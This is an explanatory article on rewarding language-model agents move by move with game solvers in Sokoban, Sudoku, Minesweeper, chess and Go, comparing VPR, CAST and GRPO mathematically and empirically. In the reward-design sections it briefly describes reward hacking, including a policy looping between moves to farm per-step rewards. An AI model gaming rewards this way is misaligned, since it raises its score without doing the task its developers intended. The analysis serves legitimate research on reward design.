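# Search-based oracles as rewards for training language-model agents, and how oracle strength limits what they learn

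## What does it mean to train a language model against a search oracle?

A search-based oracle is a program that takes a position in a game or puzzle, looks ahead through possible continuations, and returns a best move or a value for the position. To train a language model against such an oracle, researchers let the model play, run the oracle on the positions that come up, and use the results to reward each of the model's moves. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its actions and is adjusted to make highly rewarded actions more probable. After training, the model plays without the oracle.

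Search is also commonly used to guide a language model through a single problem without changing its parameters. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from search whose results are used to update the parameters permanently, which is the purpose of oracle rewards. Games suit this kind of training because their rules are exact and good solvers already exist. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that purpose-built solvers finish puzzle games efficiently, while general-purpose language models still play them unreliably.

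### A game of Sokoban in text

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. Wang and colleagues give the model the board as characters, with # for a wall, an underscore for an empty square, X for a box, O for a target and P for the player. A very small board in this notation, invented here for illustration, looks like this:

```
######
#____#
#_X_O#
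#_P__#
######
```

The prompt explains the rules and lists the four moves: up, down, left and right. The model writes some reasoning and then one move in a marked block. A parser extracts the move and ignores the reasoning, and the game program updates the board and prints it again. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the model's context keeps every earlier board and response. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, show the model only the current board.

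A position (many papers call it a "state") is the arrangement of the board at one moment, and an action is a single move. An episode is one whole game. Wang and colleagues end an episode when every box covers a target, when their program detects that the puzzle has become unsolvable, or when the turns run out. An illegal move leaves the board unchanged but uses up a turn.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the model chooses action a in position s. A language model produces text, so its probability of moving left is the total probability of all the responses from which the parser would extract "left". *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines the value of a position under a policy, V^π(s), as the average reward from following that policy from that position onwards. If a win earns a reward of 1 and everything else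 earns 0, the value is the probability of winning, so it depends on who is playing. On the board above, the value is 1 for a perfect player and at most 0.5 for a model that starts with "up" half the time.

Moving "up" loses because it pushes the box against the top wall, and the player would have to stand inside that wall to push the box back down. The target is one row lower, so the player can no longer win, though play may continue for dozens of turns. The shortest solution is left, up, right, right, in which the player walks round to the left of the box and pushes it twice. The starting position's cost-to-go, the least number of further actions needed to win, is therefore four.

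### Outcome reward, process reward and credit assignment

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, given once at the end: 1 for a solved puzzle, 0 for anything else. It measures what researchers want, but it carries very little information about individual moves. If the model solves the puzzle by playing right, left, left, up, right, right, all six moves get the same reward of 1, even though two of them were wasted. If it plays right, left, up, and then wanders until the turns run out, the harmless moves get the same 0 as the one push that lost the game.

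Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long episode caused its result. It is possible with outcome rewards, because over enough games the fatal push will appear more often in losses than in wins, and so will receive a lower reward on average. But the number of games needed grows as episodes get longer and wins get rarer.

A process reward is a reward for an intermediate action. An oracle can supply one by evaluating the board before and after a move. On the example board, it would find a cost-to-go of four before the first move, three after "left", and no solution after "up". The oracle can therefore identify the fatal push as soon as the model makes it, regardless of what happens later.

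### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most experiments on oracle rewards either modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or use it as the baseline to beat. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics, introduced the algorithm. The usual method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate values, and compares each result with that estimate. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when a reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each result with the average over several attempts at the same task.

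Let μ be the mean of the rewards in a group of attempts and σ their standard deviation. The advantage of attempt i, which earned the reward R_i, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model plays eight games from the same starting board and wins two. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives centred rewards of +0.75 for each win and −0.25 for each loss. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives about +1.73 for each win and about −0.58 for each loss. GRPO then assigns each game's result to every token of every turn in that game, so wasted steps in a won game receive +1.73, while a good "left" in a game the model later lost receives −0.58.

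The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. GRPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With the clipping radius of 0.2 that Yuan and colleagues use, the objective stops improving once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable. A penalty on the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a reference copy discourages larger drifts.

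GRPO computes an answer's advantage entirely by comparing it with the other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO therefore often runs with far more samples per prompt than its predecessors. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. Yuan et al. and Wang et al. both sample eight games per starting board, presumably in part because each sample is a whole game.

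When the model is weak, small groups often contain no wins. If the model loses all eight games in a group, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 5.2 percent of its 7-by-7 Sokoban boards with three boxes. At that rate, about 65 percent of groups of eight would contain no win if all boards were equally hard. Boards differ in difficulty, so the actual share is higher.

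GRPO does not require outcome rewards. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version that uses a learned model to score each step of a mathematical argument separately, then normalises those scores across the group.

### Checker, oracle and learned reward model

A checker tests whether a problem has been solved. For Sokoban, it tests whether every box covers a target. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with a known one and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with rewards of this kind. A checker is reliable and takes little compute, but it can't distinguish between unfinished games, so the board with the box stuck against the wall and the board one push from victory both get a 0.

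An oracle can solve the task from any position, and in principle search can turn a checker into an oracle. Breadth-first search tries every one-move continuation, then every two-move continuation, and so on until it reaches a solved board. It needs only the rules and a checker, and the first solution it finds is a shortest one. As Wei and colleagues explain, this type of search can recognise the goal but cannot estimate how far away it is. The drawback is the computation required. Yuan and colleagues use breadth-first search with a limit on its size as their Sokoban oracle, and measured an average of 98 milliseconds per move. Wang and colleagues use A*, which also estimates how far each position is from the goal so that it can examine promising positions first. In chess or Go, no search can follow every line to the end of the game, so the oracle has to stop early and return an approximation.

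An oracle that runs during training can evaluate any position the model reaches, including odd ones. It would be simpler to record a solver's games and train the model to copy them, but Wang and colleagues object that such records contain only the positions the solver visits and offer little guidance once the model strays from them. A weak player strays from them almost at once.

A learned reward model is a network trained on examples to predict how good an answer or a step is. It needs no rules or search, so it can score tasks for which nobody can write a solver. But Yuan and colleagues warn that its scores can be noisy, biased or open to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may also no longer be good enough as the policy changes, and tests a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the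 policy's new outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data. A breadth-first solver doesn't need retraining, because its answers follow from the rules of the puzzle and stay correct however the model plays.

In practice the devices overlap. The strongest programs for Go combine search with a learned network that evaluates positions, so their output depends partly on the network's estimates. Many papers call a plain answer checker a "verifier", but with oracle rewards the verifier is the rule that turns the oracle's answer into a score for the action the model took.

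### From a teacher that improves to a teacher that stands still

Researchers trained networks on the output of searches before they applied the method to language models. Anthony and colleagues tried a version they called expert iteration on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to generate positions. A tree search, the expert, then examines each position, using 10,000 simulated continuations per move in their main experiments. The apprentice trains to reproduce the expert's choices. The method is named for the next step, in which the improved apprentice directs the search's simulations towards plausible moves and so produces a better expert for the next round.

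After imitating a plain tree search, the network alone, with no lookahead, played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Putting the network inside the search then produced a player that won 97 percent of its games against the plain search, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56 percent. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

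Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same principle on a far larger scale in AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and returns move probabilities **p** and an expected result v. A tree search guided by both produces improved move probabilities **π**, the program plays the game out against itself to a final result z, and training minimises

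$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's prediction towards the actual result, the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters θ small. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, and lost none of the 100 games in their final match.

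In both systems, the expert and the learner improved together. In most recent work with language models, only the learner improves. The solvers used by Yuan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are separate programs written for particular puzzles, and they do not improve as the language model learns. Anthony and colleagues had already noted that without expert improvement, the online version of their method reduces to DAgger, an earlier algorithm in which a learner imitates a fixed expert on positions that the learner itself reaches. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to DAgger, although their method rewards the moves the model samples instead of making it copy one prescribed move.

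A fixed oracle can limit what a model learns. In expert iteration, the expert's lead over the apprentice limits what the apprentice can gain in one round, and the next round raises that limit. With a fixed oracle, the limit stays where it is. This hardly matters for a small Sokoban puzzle, because breadth-first search finds a shortest solution and there is nothing better to learn. In chess or Go, an oracle that stops searching early will sometimes rank the worse of two moves higher. A reward for agreement then reinforces the mistake and gives the better move nothing, so a policy that collected the maximum reward would reproduce the oracle's errors along with its skill. How much this limits the model may depend on what else is rewarded. Wang and colleagues keep the reward for winning alongside the solver's signal, while Yuan and colleagues train on their three games with the oracle's signal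 alone.

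## How is a solver's verdict turned into a reward?

A solver returns a best move or a cost-to-go, but GRPO needs a number for the move the model made. The verifier computes that number from the solver's output, and different verifiers can turn the same output into quite different rewards. For example, an invented Sokoban position has several boxes and a cost-to-go of 7. Its four moves lead to positions with costs-to-go of 6, 7 and 8, and to a dead end where a box is stuck in a corner and the puzzle is unsolvable. Existing verifiers differ mostly in how they treat the three moves that make no progress.

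### Membership in the oracle action set

The simplest verifier checks whether the model's move is one of the best available. In Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR), the method of Yuan and colleagues, the oracle action set A*(s) contains every action the oracle counts as equally best in position s, and the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a \in A^*(s) \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is another legal action} \\ -1 & \text{if } a \text{ is illegal} \end{cases}$$

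The four moves in the example therefore earn 1, 0, 0 and 0.

In Sokoban, breadth-first search finds the set, which contains every move that begins a shortest solution. On the small board in the previous section, only "left" is in the set at the start. When the player has to cross open floor diagonally, two moves may begin equally short solutions, and both earn +1.

Each Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, a completed grid G*. Writing digit d in row i and column j is correct if G*[i, j] = d, so a puzzle with 40 blanks has 40 correct moves at the start. A wrong digit often breaks no rule when the model writes it and leads to a contradiction only many moves later, but the verifier detects the error immediately. Sudoku is an exception to the formula because a legal but wrong digit earns −1. The order in which the model fills the cells doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess in a difficult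 cell earns as much as a digit the model has worked out.

Minesweeper hides its mines, so the oracle has to work with probabilities. Yuan and colleagues consider the set Ω(s) of all mine layouts that fit the numbers revealed so far. The probability that a cell c contains a mine is the share of those layouts that put a mine there:

$$P(c \text{ is a mine} \mid s) = \frac{|\{\omega \in \Omega(s) : c \text{ is a mine in } \omega\}|}{|\Omega(s)|}$$

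The oracle action set contains revealing any cell with the lowest mine probability and flagging any cell with a mine probability of 1. When every hidden cell carries some risk, revealing the least risky one earns +1 even if it hits a mine and ends the game, because the reward depends only on the information available to the model.

A version of the paper that uses Tic-Tac-Toe instead of Sokoban runs a tree search to estimate a value Q(s, a) for each move. The set contains the moves with the highest estimate. Estimates from thousands of simulations rarely tie, so the set will usually contain a single move even when several are equally good. This version also returns a reward of only 1 or 0.

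### State groups

The standard form of GRPO compares whole games that start from the same board. Once the games diverge, their tenth moves, for example, are made from different positions, so comparing them mixes the quality of the move with the difficulty of the position. VPR avoids this with state groups. The model produces four candidate responses to the same position, the oracle scores all four, and the game continues with one of the top-scoring candidates.

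If the four candidates were the four moves in the example, their mean score would be 0.25. Subtracting this mean gives +0.75 for the best move and −0.25 for each of the others. Yuan and colleagues also whiten the scores, which means rescaling them to a common variance. As with a group of eight lost games, the model learns nothing from a position where all four candidates earn the same score, even if all four are right.

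The paper's Tic-Tac-Toe version doesn't use state groups. It collects 128 games from different starting positions and normalises the scores at each turn across all the games still running. A correct move in a trivial position therefore gets the same advantage as a correct move in a very hard one, if both come at the same turn.

Playing a top-scoring candidate also changes which positions come up in training. If the model chooses an oracle action 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent candidates is an oracle action is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Training games therefore go much better than games the model plays alone, and they reach late positions that a weak player would seldom see. But the model gets less practice in the positions its own mistakes lead to, which it will face when it plays without the oracle.

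### Progress towards the goal

CAST, short for Credit Assignment from Solver Teachers, uses the cost-to-go N(s) instead of a set of best moves. Wang and colleagues start from a shortest-path problem in which every action costs 1, so the value of a position is −N(s). The advantage of an action is the amount by which it improves on the solver's own play from the same position. In a game without chance, this is

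$$A(s_t, a_t) = -1 + N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

A best move lowers the cost-to-go by exactly one, so its advantage is zero, and every other move has a negative advantage. To make progress positive, CAST adds 1:

$$\tilde{A}(s_t, a_t) = N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

What counts as one step depends on the game. In Rush Hour, where the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them, a slide of any length counts as one step.

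The moves to 6, 7 and 8 in the example score +1, 0 and −1. The dead end has an infinite cost-to-go, so its score would be infinitely negative. CAST caps the penalty at −N(s_t), here −7, as though the model had lost the seven steps needed to win the game.

On a board that needs dozens of moves, a single dead end could still outweigh everything else in the update. CAST therefore compresses the scores with the inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which is nearly linear near zero and grows only logarithmically for large values. This turns the four scores into about 0.88, 0, −0.88 and −2.64. CAST then divides each compressed score by the root mean square of the compressed scores over all turns in the training batch, so that games with long and short solutions produce signals of similar size.

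Wang and colleagues do not subtract the mean, because they want a score of zero to keep meaning "no progress". This choice does not affect the expected policy gradient, because adding the same constant to the score of every action in a position does not change it. The paper's proofs rely on that fact. The choice can still matter in a finite batch, where the constant does not cancel exactly.

Writing h for the compressed and rescaled score, the combined advantage for turn t of game i is

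$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, h(\tilde{A}_{i,t}), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

and every token of that turn receives it. If a batch consisted of only the four example moves, the root mean square would be about 1.46, and the solver's contributions would be +0.06, 0, −0.06 and −0.18. These are small next to the outcome advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 that GRPO assigns when two games in eight are won. The best move in a lost game would still receive a total of −0.52, so the update would discourage it, only slightly less than the other moves in that game. When the model loses all eight games, the solver's contribution is the only signal left.

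For Minesweeper, Wang and colleagues define cost as the number of reveals that a particular solver, using only visible information, would need to clear the board. The cost is infinite if the solver would hit a mine. But the mines on each training board are fixed, so luck affects the reward. Suppose two cells remain, and the visible numbers make each equally likely to be the one mine. VPR gives +1 for revealing either cell. If the solver would happen to guess right, CAST gives +1 for the safe cell and the dead-end penalty for the mine.

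### Win probability

Most chess positions have no known distance to a win, so Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, use an estimated probability of winning. Their reward for a move is

$$r(s,a) = Q_\theta(s,a) \in [0,1]$$

where Q_θ is a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. A move with a 67 percent chance earns 0.67. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from 15 billion position-move pairs annotated by the chess program Stockfish. It does no search of its own when the training program queries it, so the lookahead comes second-hand, from Stockfish's annotations.

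The language model sees a position from a chess puzzle with a list of the legal moves, and answers with one move. GRPO compares eight answers to the same position. The model also gets small rewards, weighted at 0.1 each, for using the right format and for writing in English. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues train other models with a reward of 1 for the puzzle's listed solution and 0 for any other move. This is a membership reward with a single move in the set.

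A win probability distinguishes a slight inaccuracy from a blunder, but GRPO can erase that distinction when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven answers have a win probability of 0.99 and the eighth has 0.98. The seven each get an advantage of +0.38, and the eighth gets −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.10. Graded rewards help mainly when a group contains at least three different reward values, because the division preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

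### Rank among the engine's top moves

Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the probability with the move's rank among all legal moves, scaled between 0 and 1. Their printed formula gives the best move 0 and the worst 1, presumably by mistake. The two rewards led to similar final results.

A more elaborate rank reward comes from Go. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, train a language model called LoGos with the help of KataGo, an open-source Go engine that uses tree search. For each position, they take KataGo's ten top moves and their win rates. LoGos has to name a move and estimate its win rate. Let w be KataGo's win rate for the chosen move, w* the win rate of the best move, and ŵ the model's estimate. With φ(x) = 10x/(1 + 10x), a penalty that rises quickly and then levels off below 1, the reward is

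$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1\,\varphi(|\hat{w}-w|) & \text{rank } 1 \\ 0.8 - 0.1\,\varphi(|\hat{w}-w|) - 0.2\,\varphi(w^*-w) & \text{ranks } 2 \text{ to } 3 \\ 0.6 - 0.1\,\varphi(|\hat{w}-w|) - 0.2\,\varphi(w^*-w) & \text{ranks } 4 \text{ to } 10 \\ 0.1 & \text{any other move in the correct format} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose KataGo gives its best move a win rate of 55 percent. The model picks the second-ranked move, which has a win rate of 52 percent, and estimates that move's win rate at 60 percent. It loses about 0.04 for the bad estimate and 0.05 for the weaker move, which leaves a reward of 0.71. The constants ensure that, in any one position, a top-ranked move always earns more than a second-ranked one, however badly the model estimates the win rate.

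The bands also create sudden jumps. If the two best moves differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which may just be noise in the engine's search, the better one can earn 1 while the other earns at most 0.80. Lower down, the eleventh-best move and the worst move both earn 0.1.

Ma and colleagues run KataGo on positions from human games before training, then look up the rewards during training. The chess model trains on positions from a puzzle database. Neither model plays on from its own moves during training, so the training includes few of the odd positions that a weak player creates.

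### What each reward cannot distinguish

The table applies each type of reward to the position with a cost-to-go of 7. The win probabilities assume perfect play after the move and no limit on turns, and the ranks run from 1 for the best move to 0 for the worst.

| Reward | Move to 6 | Move to 7 | Move to 8 | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress | 1 | 0 | −1 | −7 |
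| Progress after asinh | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 | −2.64 |
| Win probability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaled rank | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

A membership reward, which checks only whether a move is among the solver's best moves, gives the same score to a wasted step and a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable. The model therefore learns which moves are best but not which mistakes are worse than others. This matters most in positions where it rarely finds the best move.

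Win probability has the opposite weakness. It clearly separates the fatal push from the other three moves, but it gives those three the same reward because a perfect player can still win after any of them. The model therefore gains nothing by moving towards the goal, and could walk back and forth indefinitely while earning the maximum reward on every move. Rank keeps the moves in order but discards how much better one is than another, so the drop in reward from a small detour to a lost game is no larger than the drop from the best move to an idle one.

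Progress gives each of the four moves here a different score, but different kinds of move sometimes score the same. An illegal move leaves the board unchanged and scores 0, the same as a legal move that gains nothing. The dead-end penalty also depends on how much of the puzzle remains. With one step left to win, a fatal push scores −1, the same as a harmless step backwards, so the outcome reward has to distinguish the two.

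### Immediate credit

In reinforcement learning, the credit for an action usually includes the rewards that come after it. The return from turn t is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. VPR sets γ to 0, so the credit for each move is simply its own score.

If membership rewards were added up over a game, a model could earn more by looping than by solving the puzzle. On the small board from the previous section, it could alternate between "right" and "left". "Right" wastes a step and earns 0, but "left" is then the best move and earns +1. Over 30 turns the model would collect 15 points without touching the box, while the shortest solution earns 4. A discount factor of zero removes the incentive to loop, because "right" earns 0 whatever follows, and "left" already earns +1 from the starting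 position.

When each action is credited immediately, its later consequences affect the reward only if the oracle accounts for them. Yuan and colleagues argue that their oracles do, because search looks ahead, the Sudoku solution reflects the whole grid, and the Minesweeper probabilities are based on everything revealed so far. The argument is strongest for Sokoban and Sudoku. In Minesweeper, the oracle minimises only the risk of the next reveal. A slightly riskier cell might reveal a number that settles the rest of the board, and choosing it might win more games, but VPR would give that choice 0. CAST also gives its solver score to a single turn, but its outcome term still rewards choices whose benefits come later.

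### Potential-based shaping

Researchers have long known that extra rewards can lead a learner astray in this way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. It takes a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every position, and rewards each move with

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

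With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole game add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If every ending has the same potential, each policy gains the same total from a given start, so the extra rewards cannot change how the policies rank.

If Φ(s) = −N(s), the extra reward is CAST's progress score before the cap and the compression. On the small board, the wasteful solution (right, left, left, up, right, right) scores −1 once and +1 five times, for a total of 4. The shortest solution also totals 4, and walking back and forth totals 0. The theorem holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one, because the errors cancel when the rewards are summed.

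CAST's processing breaks this cancellation. Under the cap, the penalty for a dead end depends on the position the model came from, so no single potential fits. A push that raises the cost-to-go by 3, followed by three moves that each lower it by 1, adds up to 0 in raw progress. After asinh compression, it adds up to −1.82 + 3 × 0.88, or about +0.83, so a learner that summed these scores could gain reward by making a bad push and then recovering. Dividing by the batch's root mean square also makes the weight of the solver's signal relative to winning vary from batch to batch. VPR's membership scores are not differences in potential, and Yuan and colleagues make no general claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

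Using scores as immediate credit removes the guarantee even if the scores are not processed, because they cancel only when they are added up. An appendix by Wang and colleagues inadvertently illustrates this. They apply the theorem to show that the solver's advantage is equivalent to another reward, which is −1 for every action in their deterministic games. The two are equivalent if the learner adds up rewards over a whole game. But CAST uses its solver signal as an immediate weight on a single turn. Used this way, the solver's advantage favours the best move, while a weight of −1 on every action would teach the model nothing.

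Losing the guarantee does little harm when the solver is exact, because the move that most reduces cost-to-go is on a shortest path to the goal. When the solver is approximate, immediate credit gives a high reward to bad moves that the solver overrates, so the policy can learn to prefer them. With true potential-based shaping, the same mistakes could slow learning but could not change which policy is best.

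## Do models rewarded move by move play better than models rewarded only for winning?

In both main sets of experiments, models rewarded for each move ended up stronger in every game than models rewarded only for winning. Their lead ranged from about 4 percentage points to more than 50, and it depended heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Why longer games should widen the gap

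Suppose a game takes T steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step loses the game. The model then wins with probability p^T, which shrinks quickly as games get longer. In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use this simplified game to compare how strongly the two kinds of reward push a model towards correct steps.

A single parameter θ sets p at every step through the logistic function. Let a_t be 1 if step t is right and 0 if it is wrong. The log-probability of the chosen action then has the derivative a_t − p with respect to θ. The policy gradient is the average of this derivative weighted by the reward, after subtracting the average reward. If every right step earns 1, each step contributes the average of (a_t − p)², which is p(1 − p). If only a win earns 1, each step contributes p^T(1 − p), because step t affects the result only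 when all the other steps are right. Over the whole game, the totals are

$$g_{\text{per step}} = T\,p\,(1-p), \qquad g_{\text{outcome}} = T\,p^{T}(1-p)$$

For a fixed p, the per-step signal therefore scales as T and the outcome signal as T·p^T. With p = 0.9 and T = 40, and with the constants included, the signals are 3.6 and 0.059, so the per-step signal is about 61 times as strong. At p = 0.9, the outcome signal grows until the game is nine or ten steps long and then falls.

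The gap narrows as the model improves. At p = 0.99, the outcome signal over 40 steps is 68 percent of the per-step signal. The argument therefore applies mostly to weak players in long games.

It also makes strong assumptions: the steps are independent, one parameter controls them all, the verifier is exact, and no mistake can be repaired. Sudoku fits these assumptions fairly well, because a puzzle with 40 blanks needs 40 correct digits. Sokoban fits them less well, because a player can recover from most wasted steps. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be only a constant factor where success doesn't require every step to be right.

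The calculation also leaves out GRPO's normalisation, which amplifies rare wins by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a very large group, this would cut the ratio from 61 to about 24. It helps much less in groups of eight, because this model wins only 1.5 percent of its games and 89 percent of such groups would contain no wins. The current version of the paper no longer contains the argument.

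Some theoretical work suggests that outcome rewards need not be so far behind step-by-step rewards. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), by Jia and colleagues, compares learning from the reward at each step with learning from only the episode's total. According to the summary in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), learning from totals can match learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the episode length, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough and the learner can represent the right solution. Gaps seen in experiments may therefore come from the training algorithms rather than a lack of information. For learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, the 2026 paper puts the disadvantage of seeing only totals at one extra factor of the episode length.

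These results are compatible with the exponential gap. If a weak model wins only 1.5 percent of its games, those games contain few examples of winning play. The theory also compares two ways of revealing the same rewards. In Sokoban, the task's rewards are zero until the final move, so revealing them step by step would add nothing. An oracle adds the results of a search, which the task's rewards do not contain.

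### The results of Verifiable Process Rewards

In the current version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues train a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, and compare VPR with GRPO rewarded only for winning. The figures are percentages of games won.

| Game | GRPO, outcome reward | VPR, reward for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.2 | 28.4 |
| Sudoku | 29.0 | 80.6 |
| Minesweeper | 4.2 | 32.6 |

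The highest possible score depends on the game. A player that followed the Sudoku oracle would solve every puzzle, because the oracle holds the completed grid. The Minesweeper oracle would lose some games, because it has to guess when no hidden cell is certainly safe. VPR's 32.6 percent in Minesweeper is therefore closer to its oracle's level than to 100 percent. In Sokoban, the model is far from its oracle's level and fails on more than two thirds of the boards.

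The first version of the paper, from May 2026, uses Tic-Tac-Toe with a tree-search oracle instead of Sokoban. Both versions include Sudoku and Minesweeper, but with very different results.

| Game and version | Outcome reward | VPR | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, first version | 48.4 | 56.3 | 7.8 |
| Sudoku, current version | 29.0 | 80.6 | 51.6 |
| Minesweeper, first version | 3.9 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
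| Minesweeper, current version | 4.2 | 32.6 | 28.4 |

Figures from the two versions can't be compared with each other. For example, subtracting the old baseline from the current VPR score for Sudoku would give a lead of 32 points that no experiment measured.

The method also changed between the versions. Only the current version uses state groups, and the four candidate responses at each position require extra text generation. Yuan and colleagues do not give the GRPO baseline a matching amount of generation. Some of the much larger lead may come from this extra generation, or from the better positions that state groups lead to, rather than from the reward itself. A GRPO run with the same amount of generated text would help separate these explanations.

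The lower Sudoku baseline may have a related cause. The untrained model in the first version solved 3.9 percent of its puzzles, so a batch of 128 games would contain about five wins, and normalising across the whole batch would turn those wins into a usable signal. The current version compares eight games from the same board. At a similar success rate, most of these groups would contain no win.

### What the first version adds

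The first version trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, for 100 updates. Besides the outcome reward, it included a baseline that scores each move without an oracle. After each move, the model plays out 100 continuations without its usual reasoning to estimate its chance of success, and the reward is the change in that estimate. This resembles the tree-search approach, but the estimates depend on the model's own weak play.

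In Tic-Tac-Toe, where perfect play against a strong opponent gives an average return of 0, the untrained model scored −0.31 when moving first and −0.35 when moving second. Training with the outcome reward raised these scores to −0.18 and −0.21, the play-out reward to −0.11 and −0.20, and VPR to −0.09 and −0.11. The standard deviations are 0.03 to 0.05, so the models trained with VPR and the play-out reward are effectively tied when moving first.

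Rewarding every move does not guarantee better play. In Sudoku, the model trained with the play-out reward solved 34.7 percent of puzzles, while the model trained with the outcome reward solved 48.4 percent. In Minesweeper, they won 2.3 percent and 3.9 percent of games, a difference too small to mean much. In Tic-Tac-Toe, training with a very weak tree-search oracle made the model play worse than it had before training.

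The Sudoku results are a rough test of the scaling argument. If all 40 digits were independent and equally difficult, the untrained model's success rate of 3.9 percent would correspond to p = 0.92, and the outcome signal would start at about 4 percent of the per-step signal. Yet outcome training produced 85 percent as much improvement as VPR. The digits are also not independent. If they were, a success rate of 48.4 percent would require about 98 percent of them to be correct, but the outcome-trained model filled only 82.8 percent of cells correctly. Its errors evidently cluster in certain games, perhaps because one wrong digit leads to others.

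Yuan and colleagues report the spread over repeated evaluations of the same trained model. This spread reflects chance in the test games but not in training, where two runs with identical settings can end at different levels. Chance in a single training run is unlikely to explain a lead of 50 points, but it could explain part of a lead of 6 or 8. The first version of the paper is also slightly inconsistent about its evaluation. It describes three runs of 100 games each, which would make any average success rate a multiple of a third of a percentage point. The reported rates include 3.91, 48.43 and 56.25, so the number of games was presumably different.

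### CAST on seen and unseen difficulty

Wang and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison. CAST adds its solver signal to games the model plays anyway, so it needs no extra text generation. On Sokoban, solver queries take an estimated 0.007 percent of training time. The reported scores are averages over three independent runs, but the tables don't show how much the runs differed.

All the trained models start from a newer version of Qwen3-4B and receive the same outcome reward. Besides GRPO, the baselines are:

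- GSPO, which limits how far the probability of a whole response can change, where GRPO limits each token separately.
- DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. CAST is built on it, so DAPO is what remains when the solver signal is removed.
- GiGPO, which gives credit to individual moves without a solver, by comparing moves made from the same position in different games.

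The models train on 6-by-6 boards with two boxes in Sokoban, seven mines in Minesweeper and seven vehicles in Rush Hour. Wang and colleagues test each model on 200 new boards of the same difficulty and 200 harder ones, with four attempts at each board. The harder Sokoban boards are 7 by 7 with three boxes, the harder Minesweeper boards are 7 by 7 with ten mines, and the harder Rush Hour boards have nine vehicles. The table gives success rates in percent, where "seen" means the training difficulty and "unseen" means the harder boards.

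| Game and difficulty | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO | GiGPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, seen | 44.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
| Sokoban, unseen | 16.8 | 30.5 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| Minesweeper, seen | 4.5 | 9.7 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 44.7 |
| Minesweeper, unseen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| Rush Hour, seen | 1.1 | 53.8 | 24.8 | 32.5 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
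| Rush Hour, unseen | 0.5 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 31.3 | 39.5 |
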